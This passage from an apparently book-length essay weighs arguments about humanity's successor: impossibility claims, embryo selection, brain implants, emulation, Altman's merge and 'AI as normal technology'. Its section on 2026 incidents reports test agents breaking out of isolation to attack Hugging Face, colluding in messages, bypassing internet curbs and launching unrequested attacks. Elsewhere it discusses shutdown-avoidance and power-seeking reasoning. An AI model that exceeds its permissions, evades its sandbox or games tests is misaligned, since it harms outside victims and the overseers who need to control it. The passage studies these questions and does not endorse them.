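The third argument is the most ambitious, because it denies that machines can match our abilities at all. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial intelligence equal to ours is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. With the explanation that Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, gives of it, their argument runs as follows:

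1. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers need a mathematical model of the system that produces human intelligence.
2. That system, the brain and the rest of the central nervous system, is a complex dynamic system.
3. Nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run on a computer.
4. So nobody can build the machine.

A system is "complex" here if its parts change as they interact, small differences can have large effects, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings. A jet engine is merely complicated, because its many parts have fixed jobs and engineers can predict what they will do together. Fjelland repeats the book's example of a complex system, an archaeon, which is a single-celled organism similar to a bacterium. It involves interactions between more than 100,000 biomolecules, and no one can model the whole organism, let alone a brain.

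Landgrebe and Smith argue that conversation can't be modelled either. They give the example of how long to pause before replying. The right length is different at a memorial dinner and at a cocktail party, and it can depend on the other person's status or on whether they have just looked at their phone. A machine would have to understand the whole situation to get it right. They think training on examples doesn't solve this, because examples only show how people have behaved so far, and new situations keep arising.

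The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) contrasts Landgrebe and Smith's book with Elon Musk's 2020 statement that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. Musk's deadline has passed, but "never" is a much stronger claim than "not by 2025". The second edition keeps the core argument (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025).

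Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that the argument for impossibility shows only that artificial general intelligence can't be built in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that every other kind of theory would fail. A survey of existing methods, however thorough, can't rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet. That would take a proof like Turing's, which established that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

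It's also unclear how accurate a model of the brain would have to be. A weather model can produce a realistic year of Norwegian weather, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon next year. Similarly, Turing argued that a machine could behave like a plausible brain without predicting what any actual brain will do. Demanding accuracy is more reasonable when the goal is to copy a particular person, since a copy that soon thinks differently from the original might not count as that person's survival.

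The argument's most important step is the assumption that engineers need a model of the mind to match what it does. Evolution produced human brains without a model of anything, and nobody modelled Ke Jie's brain to beat him at Go. AlphaGo's developers needed a way to tell good play from bad and a network they could adjust many times until it played well. Similarly, aeroplane designers didn't have to understand how a goose's muscles work.

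Landgrebe and Smith can fairly answer that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas conversation has neither. But language models learnt to converse without anyone modelling the people who wrote their training data, and one has passed a short version of Turing's imitation game. That game uses typed messages, which hide cues such as pauses and glances at phones. This leaves a much narrower claim about longer, face-to-face dealings with people, where machines could still plausibly fail. A machine that failed in this way might still be very good at designing weapons.

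Another difficulty for the argument is that humans came to dominate the planet without complete models of the economy, the climate or one another, and our predictions about all three are often wrong. If partial and mistaken models were enough for us, it's hard to see why a machine would need perfect ones.

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that machines can't reach human-level intelligence, it doesn't follow that machines can't rule the world, because dominance doesn't require every human ability. They also argue that robots will have no will of their own, but this is the argument about agency again, with the same problems. Their main argument isn't really about life. It relies on the complexity of brains, which economies and the weather share, so at most it shows that engineers can't design a rival mind from a model. The argument might not apply to an intelligence that somebody trained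 or grew without understanding how it worked, whether or not it was alive.

The argument also gives people who find it reassuring a reason to worry. Minai points out that a generally intelligent machine would itself be a complex system in a complex environment, so nobody could foresee every situation it would meet or how it would behave. The harder such systems are to model, the less we should trust assurances that a particular one will stay under control.

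Fjelland thinks machines will never have general intelligence but may still rule the world. He argues that what technology does to us is just as important as what it can do. He calls some of the most serious harms a "degeneration effect". Wells and Butler had similar worries about comfort and dependence. If people forget how to do the work that keeps them in charge, the machines that do it for them don't need to be as intelligent as people once were.

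## The case that the successor will be enhanced or merged humans

If humans could make themselves more intelligent, they might keep ahead of machines or merge with them, and humanity's successors would be its descendants. Parents could choose or alter their children's genes, surgeons could connect brains to computers, and engineers could copy a brain into software or build computers from living neurons. Some of these methods are much further along than others, and they differ in how much of the resulting successor would be living tissue.

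### Choosing embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and clinics already test some of them for serious single-gene diseases. Intelligence is harder to predict, because thousands of genetic variants affect it and most have tiny effects. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and intelligence test results of large numbers of people. Adding up the effects of an embryo's variants gives a polygenic score, and parents can choose to have the highest-scoring embryo implanted.

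The expected gain depends on how much predicted IQ varies among the embryos and how far the best of *n* is likely to be above the average. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed in 2014 that the standard deviation among embryos was 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten would then be expected to exceed the average by 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, which the post compares to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

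The post calls 7.5 points conservative because real siblings' IQs vary by at least that much. But parents can choose only by predicted scores, which vary less. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that siblings also have only half the genetic variance of the whole population. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. A standard deviation of 7.5 points is a variance of about 56, a quarter of that. For predicted scores to vary that much among siblings, they would have to explain half of the variation in IQ across the population, and no existing score comes close.

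*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a newer score on thousands of sibling pairs. After correcting for the unreliability of short intelligence tests, it found that a sibling whose score was one standard deviation higher was on average about 0.45 standard deviations higher in general ability. The standard deviation of scores among siblings is about 0.71 (the square root of a half) times the population's, so the standard deviation of their predicted IQs is 15 × 0.45 × 0.71, or about 4.8 points.

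| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain with a spread of 7.5 points | Gain with a spread of 4.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.6 |

Critics put the gain lower. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* calculates that even the best possible score of this kind would add only about 6 points with ten embryos, less than the 8 points by which a person's results typically differ between two tests taken a month apart. It bases this limit on a study of siblings' test results, and correcting for unreliable tests would raise it, so the gap between this estimate and the higher one is smaller than it looks. *How to Make Superbabies*, which favors enhancement, also gives about 6 points for ten embryos and only 11.5 for two hundred. In *Want a tall, smart child?*, researchers in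 Melbourne expect "perhaps a few IQ points" and call the predictions extremely uncertain.

Many families would gain less. Ten healthy embryos is optimistic for one couple. The 2026 score keeps only 66 per cent of its effect in African Americans, which would reduce the gain from 7.4 points to about 5. Outsiders can't fully check the score because the researchers kept its formula secret for commercial reasons. Fertility clinics don't offer this kind of screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

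A gain of 7 points could still matter. If every couple chose from ten embryos in this way, three or four times as many people would have an IQ above 145. But nearly everyone would have to conceive by IVF, and the children would need about twenty years to grow up. A human generation lasts 20 to 30 years, so at 7 points a generation, a rise of 30 points would take roughly a century, even if later generations gained as much as the first. OpenAI released GPT-5 29 months after GPT-4. At that pace, developers would make eight to twelve such steps in one human generation.

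### Editing genes

Embryo selection can only pick from the embryos a couple produces, but gene editing could in principle put every favourable variant into one embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. He had tried to disable a single gene to protect twin girls from HIV, but he didn't reproduce the natural protective variant, and some of the girls' cells may have escaped editing.

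Raising intelligence noticeably would take many genetic edits, and each could go wrong. Researchers also often don't know which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, told SynBioBeta that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away" (*Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*).

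Shulman and Bostrom described a faster alternative called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Forty rounds would take about twenty years and could produce very large changes. The process would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, and the child might be only distantly related to the parents who raised it. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but as of 2026 nobody had reported a human birth by this method. Children born this way would also still take the usual time to grow up.

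### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface avoids that delay because it can work in an adult. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the brain to record electrical activity from nearby neurons. A program then learns which patterns accompany an attempt to move a hand or say a word, and turns new patterns into cursor movements or text.

Brain implants have produced impressive results for people with paralysis. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute by trying to speak, although about a quarter were wrong. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to decode the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease, with about 97 per cent accuracy. That year Neuralink gave its first human patient an implant with 1,024 electrodes. He used it to play chess on a computer,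 though many of its electrode threads soon slipped out of place.

These devices restore abilities that healthy people already have, and none had made a healthy person more intelligent by 2026. One obstacle is scale, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and Neuralink's implant has one electrode for every 84 million of them. Sending information into the brain is also much cruder than reading it out. Electrodes in the visual cortex can make a blind person see spots of light, but nobody knows how to stimulate neurons to give someone an understanding of calculus.

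A better connection between brain and computer might not help much. If people think at about 10 bits a second, as one estimate has it, even someone with a perfect link would need time to decide what to ask the computer and to understand the answer. Healthy people can already exchange information with a computer by reading and typing, without brain surgery.

### Emulating a brain

Emulation would replace the slow biological brain with software. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would trace every neuron and connection. To run the whole network on a computer, engineers would also need to know how each kind of cell responds to its inputs. If this worked, the emulation would behave like the person. It could also run faster than a brain and make copies of itself.

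A wiring diagram leaves out much of how even a small brain works. In 1986 biologists published one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but forty years later nobody had a complete working emulation of the worm. A diagram shows which neurons are connected, but not how strongly they affect one another or how chemicals in the surrounding fluid change their behaviour.

Still, in 2024 an international team completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Another group built a simplified simulation from it and correctly predicted which neurons make the fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. The simulation treated all the neurons as more or less alike, though, and it didn't learn.

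The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, and the data took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is about 1.25 million times larger, so a map at the same level of detail would take up nearly two trillion gigabytes and need a great deal of checking. Estimates of the computing power needed to run the resulting simulation differ by a factor of ten million, so the requirement might be modest or impractically large.

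### Computing with living neurons

Engineers can also combine brains and machines by putting neurons into computers. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip and connected them to the video game *Pong*. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and random noise when it missed. The researchers expected the neurons to change their activity to avoid unpredictable input, and the rallies lengthened within five minutes.

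Cortical Labs described the cells as sentient, which many neuroscientists rejected. The cells also played *Pong* poorly by human standards, while ordinary software can play it almost perfectly. Neurons are attractive for computing because they learn from little experience and use very little power. In 2025 the company began selling a computer containing such cells, with pumps and filters that it said could keep them alive for up to six months.

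Keeping the cells alive is the main difficulty. Without blood vessels, the middle of thick tissue starves, so these cultures stay small. Whatever the neurons have learnt is also lost when they die, which is the original form of what Hinton calls mortal computation. A company that grew a million cultures would therefore have to train each one separately.

### Altman's merge

None of these technologies is close to keeping humans ahead of AI, but some people think we should join the machines anyway. Sam Altman, already one of OpenAI's leaders, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that this is probably our best hope. He thought superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain interfaces would all arrive unless we destroyed ourselves first. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better for everyone to be on one team whose members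 care about each other. Otherwise, he foresaw us acting as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

Altman thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what we do and search engines influence what we think. He said it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". A definition this broad weakens his argument, because friends can want incompatible things and depending on a chatbot doesn't give anyone power over it. Software engineer Alex Hudson (2017) pointed out that this kind of merge "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them".

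Altman has continued to favour closer forms of merging. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, in The Nation, reports that he signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded after his death. *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race*, in The Debrief, reports that his brain-interface company, Merge Labs, was valued at $850 million in 2025, before it had fully launched. In May 2026, however, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The Nation doubts that most people would ever get the chance to merge. If it's right, Altman's own premise implies trouble, because merged and ordinary humans could become two groups competing for dominance.

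A deeper objection is that the machine part would soon do all the work. Suppose a person and a computer each do five hours of a ten-hour project. If the computer becomes a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over five hours, because the person is no faster. If the computer could also do the person's half at that speed, the whole project would take six minutes. Anyone competing with others would then have a strong reason to leave the person out.

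For some years, a good team of humans and computers could beat a computer playing alone at chess. Garry Kasparov promoted games between such teams in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who were also using computers. Today's best programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. But chess is unusually well suited to computers, and people may contribute for longer in work that requires trust or judgement.

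Altman can reply that he wants a merge so that humans and machines share interests, and that it therefore doesn't matter if humans contribute little, just as families don't abandon their grandparents for being slow. But then our safety would depend on the machines' concern for us, which a merge was meant to make unnecessary.

### Two organisms that became one

Separate organisms have merged into one before. About two billion years ago, two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed a partnership that became the complex cell, from which all animals and plants descend. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) raises the possibility that the growing dependence between people and AI will lead to a similar change.

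Two things that live or work together become a single evolutionary individual only if the pairs themselves meet the conditions for natural selection. One condition is that new pairs resemble the pairs they come from. Human children already resemble their parents, but they would also need a way to inherit the AI half of the pair. The copying from parents' devices that Rainey proposed in 2023 would provide one.

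He supports this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. His colleagues grew sixty mixed communities in separate wells. Every two days they kept the thirty communities closest to an even mixture and used samples from each to start two new ones. The mixtures were still there after 35 rounds. When the researchers chose communities at random instead, the green strain, which grew slightly faster, took over every time. An outside rule had made selection act on pairs of strains with no natural tie to each other. Rainey expects that continued selection would favour bacteria that cooperate until the rule is no longer needed, though this experiment didn't show that happening.

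For humans, laws or customs would set the rule. Rainey thinks selection would quickly make people more dependent on their devices, and he worries that governments or religious groups would tamper with what children inherit. He accepts that people and their hammers have also evolved together, but thinks AI is different because it learns from its user and responds immediately.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, compares several ways this might happen. Large AI systems that developers keep updating can change human evolution, but they don't have offspring, so no new individual forms. Today's language models mostly fit this description. If AI systems reproduced by themselves, their lineages could form partnerships with ours, as the two microbes did, or develop interests that conflict with ours. Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate. He also suggests that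 companies could become such individuals if they stored their routines and knowledge in AI systems and copied these to start new companies. Whether staff kept their jobs would then depend on how far they complied with the AI.

The proposal's weak point is inheritance between parents and children. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so the AI half hardly differs between families, except in its record of each user. Selection on families would also take many human generations, during which developers would repeatedly replace the AI. Companies would avoid both problems, since they could copy themselves in days and keep their own versions of the AI, but human reproduction would then have little to do with the process.

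Rainey calls his analysis of humans and AI speculative. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* describes it as a way to recognise such a transition. The institute's earlier release, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), adds that the outcome will depend less on technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship. In that release, Hochberg says the change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy.

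The complex cell is a precedent for a merger that leaves one partner subordinate. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect us. So humans and AI could merge until neither could live without the other, and humans could still lose their dominance.

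### Would the successor be biological?

Genetically enhanced humans would be biological in every sense. A person with a brain implant would still be a living organism, even if the implant did most of the thinking. Computers made from neurons are harder to classify because their cells have the chemistry of existing life but don't form an organism that can feed itself or reproduce. A factory would have to keep the cells fed and build new computers. An emulated brain would not be biological, although it would have memories of being human.

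It also matters which part of a merged successor makes the important decisions, and we couldn't learn that just by listing its parts. The dominant intelligence would still be partly biological if people made those decisions and used AI to carry them out. But living humans could also be part of the successor without controlling it, if they supplied energy and children while AI made the decisions.

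Genetic enhancement is the only one of these routes that is a real alternative to machines, and it is by far the slowest. It could still produce humanity's successor if people stopped developing AI for several generations, or if AI ran into some obstacle that brighter humans could not remove. Enhanced humans might be better at controlling AI, but they are just as likely to be better at building it.

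The other routes tend to lead to machines. Brain interfaces already rely on AI to interpret neural signals, and a person who replaced failing brain tissue with electronics over many years could end up with very little of the original brain. Emulation would turn a human into a machine in one step. Scientists who understood the brain well enough to emulate it might also build an artificial mind on the same principles, without copying anyone.

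## The case that machines will remain tools

Altman wants people to merge with machines because he expects the two to compete for dominance. Other writers think machines won't compete with us, however capable they become, either because they won't want to or because people will keep control of them.

### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker compares the fear of a machine takeover to a fear that jet planes, which already outfly eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he argues that the fear confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and it doesn't determine what the goal is. Humans have both the ability to reason and a desire to beat rivals because our ancestors evolved through natural selection, which is a competition. Engineers could build the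 ability to reason without that desire. Pinker's example is the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that uses its considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make the same case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants are among the cleverest animals, yet they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun infer that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. According to Business Insider, LeCun later told the Financial Times that the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate is "not even true for humans".

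The elephants are good evidence that an intelligent mind need not crave power, but they don't show that a mind without that craving is safe. People who drain a marsh to build houses don't want to dominate the frogs, but the frogs still lose the marsh. According to *The selfish machine*, natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas but has not shaped AI, so the reassurance from the elephants would also fail if AI systems began to evolve by competing with one another.

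### Why almost any goal might be enough

In Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), Pinker asked why a machine would want to disable its safeguards. One possible reason is that it has instrumental goals, which are goals that help it achieve its final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed several in 2008, and Bostrom restated them in 2012: staying switched on, keeping the same final goal, becoming more capable and gaining resources. In Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Bostrom says that machines with very different final goals would converge on the same instrumental ones, which he calls instrumental convergence.

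A simple calculation shows why so many goals seem to give a machine a reason to stay on. Suppose it can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among *n* others. If we picked its preferences at random, each of the *n* + 1 outcomes would be equally likely to be its favourite, so it would prefer to stay on with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). That probability is 90 per cent with nine other outcomes and 99.9 per cent with 999.

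Several researchers have proved similar but more general theorems. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading ones face five challenges. The simple version above has an obvious gap, since developers don't pick goals at random. They train systems to do what people ask, and can train them to accept being switched off.

The calculation also leaves out whether resistance would succeed. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments rely heavily on assuming that AI could take over easily. Without that assumption, a machine has to weigh what it might gain against the chance that people would catch it and retrain or erase it. Cooperation could then be the better way to get what it wants.

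Many goals also give a machine little reason to seek power. Seizing a power station, for example, wouldn't help a system write a better summary of a long document. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* suggests that instrumental convergence may hold only weakly for the goals advanced AI is likely to have. It also describes Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could consist of many separate services and need not act as an agent, though it notes that there may be pressure to build agents anyway. Such pressure would make sense, because an assistant that needs instructions at every step saves its owner less work.

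In *Instrumental succession* (2026), Preston Estep of the Mind First Foundation argues that today's language models don't fit Omohundro and Bostrom's theory. The theory is about a machine with one fixed final goal, such as Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A language model works on millions of people's requests at once and has no such goal. Estep writes that it contains goals "as a river contains water", because the goals are always changing.

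But a temporary goal can have similar effects while it lasts. If a company tells an agent to win a contract, the agent has that goal for several weeks, and extra money and permissions would help it succeed. Long-term scheming is less worthwhile when a goal is short-lived, so Estep's point weakens Bostrom's argument but doesn't refute it.

Pinker objects instead that the paperclip machine's designers would have to be brilliant enough to build it but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. The machine itself would have to know how to rearrange matter yet be too stupid to understand what its designers meant. Pinker thinks that interpreting people's intentions is part of intelligence, and that a robot that responds to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the man over its head belongs in a comedy.

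If intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals, as Pinker himself argues, then a system that understands what we meant won't necessarily do it. A tax lawyer can understand what a law is for and still spend her career finding ways round it. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, because people can limit what a machine does even if its goals are bad.

### AI as normal technology

This kind of control is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They argue that even if AI keeps improving, its effects will take decades, because improvements have to pass through several slow stages before they change much.

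In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. Researchers invent language models, and companies turn them into products such as code editors. Early users then make simple apps, and eventually society may adapt to software that fits each person's needs. Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can release a product to everyone in a day, but it can't make them change how they work.

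Safety concerns slow adoption further wherever mistakes are serious. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

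Even useful inventions can take a long time to raise productivity. Electricity did little for it in the nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

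The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is about control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They want to stop capable systems from gaining power, whereas people who fear superintelligence often assume that a capable enough system will gain it whatever we do, and so concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that engineers already use, such as giving a system access only to what it needs, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically if it crosses a limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, since that person would soon approve everything without checking or lose business to a less careful rival. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does.

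They also expect markets to encourage control, because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among developers of driverless cars, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Market pressure works less well if other people suffer the consequences of a failure, so they also want regulation. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because armed forces have strong reasons to act faster than their opponents and a long record of secrecy.

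Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will greatly outperform people using AI, except at tasks like chess where speed of calculation is decisive. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* disputes both predictions, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

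Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes it harder to believe that humans are already close to the limit of persuasiveness, but it doesn't refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often give to charity willingly.

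### Revisions and adoption in 2026

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied to critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They kept their main claim and said that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about it, since they had never predicted that progress would stall. They also don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one, to produce superintelligence, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system and a better design can't remove them. But in a footnote they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

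Adoption across the economy in 2026 looks much as they expected. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). At that rate, the share would take almost five more years to reach half. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

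AI companies are the exception. Estep cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

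This exception matters because recursive self-improvement would begin in AI companies. Their staff are keen to use AI, they can test much of its code within minutes, and no regulator has to approve each use. Slow adoption in hospitals gives the rest of us more time to adapt, but it does little to slow the companies that build the models. Those companies would still depend on chip factories and power stations run by people.

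### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without OpenAI's authorisation. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press accounts, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

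METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them, and less to steal the answers.

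Other developers' agents have attacked real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) describes break-ins, some as early as April, by three Anthropic models during tests the company had set up incorrectly. In September an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

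None of this suggests that the agents wanted to rule anyone. They were mostly in tests that asked them to hack, and where a test had faulty boundaries, an agent may not have known that its target was real. Roughly 500 of the agents in the Hugging Face case took no part in the attack. Still, the behaviour of the others fits the idea of an instrumental goal quite well, because learning how a test assigns marks is useful for almost any task in it. Estep argues that AI systems reported to deceive people or resist shutdown are imitating human behaviour in their training data, and this explanation might apply here as well. Knowing that would help to prevent further attacks, although an attack that comes from imitation does just as much damage to the victim.

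The incidents weaken Pinker and LeCun's case only narrowly, by showing that a lack of ambition is not enough to keep a system within its instructions. In 2018 Pinker observed that no program had made a move towards "taking over the lab or enslaving their programmers". That was still true in 2026, but agents with no apparent desire for power had exceeded their permissions and harmed outsiders.

The evidence on control is more mixed. OpenAI had believed that its agents were isolated, and it took a week after the attack ended to link them to it. But the agents didn't stop people from intervening. OpenAI contained them and later paused some training for two weeks. After the September incident it announced a broader pause, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably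 stayed within its authorised scope. So people could still switch the systems off, but the ordinary engineering controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend had failed or were missing.

Controls may also have to improve quickly. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) describes simulations in which testers turned off some of the model's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the figures count completed attacks, the newer model may be better at carrying them out but no more inclined to try.

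### Power that people hand over

Estep thinks the people debating motive have mostly overlooked the motives of AI companies. These companies already protect their systems from attack and shutdown, stop rivals from copying them, make them more capable, and raise money for more chips and electricity. Omohundro and Bostrom expected a machine to seek nearly the same things for itself. The companies do this to make money and stay ahead of one another, so it happens whether or not the AI wants anything.

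In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, Stock (2026) makes a similar point with a joke. He imagines a superintelligence plotting to trick people into building it power stations and chip factories, mining rare minerals for it, and giving it control of their weapons. He points out that people are already doing these things without being tricked.

In the second stage of Estep's "instrumental succession", the AI takes over these activities from the people who began them. He compares this to a car whose self-driving system learns from everything its human driver does and gradually does more of the driving, until the steering wheel and pedals no longer work. Companies would similarly hand over control one decision at a time, and training could pass on to the AI their habit of protecting and strengthening it. Estep notes the similarity to other accounts of gradual disempowerment, in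 which humans lose influence without a sudden takeover.

The first stage is well supported, since anyone can watch companies raise money and build data centres. The second is much more speculative. Estep's main evidence is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, but the person who does the work often isn't the one in charge. A minister can decide her department's policy without writing any of its reports. Claude's share of research leadership is closer to the evidence Estep needs, but Anthropic's staff still supervise that work. His argument becomes stronger if AI produces work that its supervisors can't properly check, because their approval would then mean very little.

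Estep asks whether anyone would want to shut down an AI that ran critical infrastructure, which echoes Butler's worry about machines that people can no longer switch off. Stock doesn't expect a doomsday, but he imagines a superintelligence that wants to be rid of us, waits a hundred years while we come to rely on it for transport, food and power, and then turns itself off. Turning off a system like that would hurt people far more than it would hurt the machine, so people could not credibly threaten to do it.

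If Estep is right, the argument from motive doesn't rule out displacement, because humans could give away the final say even if Pinker and LeCun are correct that no machine will ever want power. Their argument is still a good reply to stories in which a machine turns on us out of hatred or ambition. Zador and LeCun come close to Estep's view when they write that if the worst happened, we would have "only ourselves to blame". But they also say that the robots would remain under our command, which a lack of motive can't guarantee.

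But Estep hasn't shown that people will give their power away. A company that buys chips for its AI is increasing its own power for now, much as a factory owner does by buying better machinery. The company would lose control only if it could no longer override the AI or no longer dared to. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that companies have good commercial reasons to avoid this, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

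Their reply is convincing while the mistakes are frequent and easy to see. It becomes less convincing as AI improves, because the more often a system is right, the harder it is to justify paying people to check it. The comparison with electricity also becomes less reassuring. No country could now switch off its electricity for long, but electricity doesn't make decisions, so depending on it left people in charge. A country that depended as heavily on AI to run its economy and defend its borders might hardly ever dare to overrule it, even with the full legal right to do so.

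Estep advises people to go along with the process and shape it. He wants them to keep merging with AI, and suggests helping the major AI systems merge into one, which he thinks would have little reason to harm us once it had no rivals. Helping them merge would be a strange choice for anyone who hopes that machines will remain tools, because a single system without rivals would be the hardest to replace. If Estep were wrong about its behaviour, people would have no other AI of comparable power to use against it.

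## Could machines sustain themselves without people?

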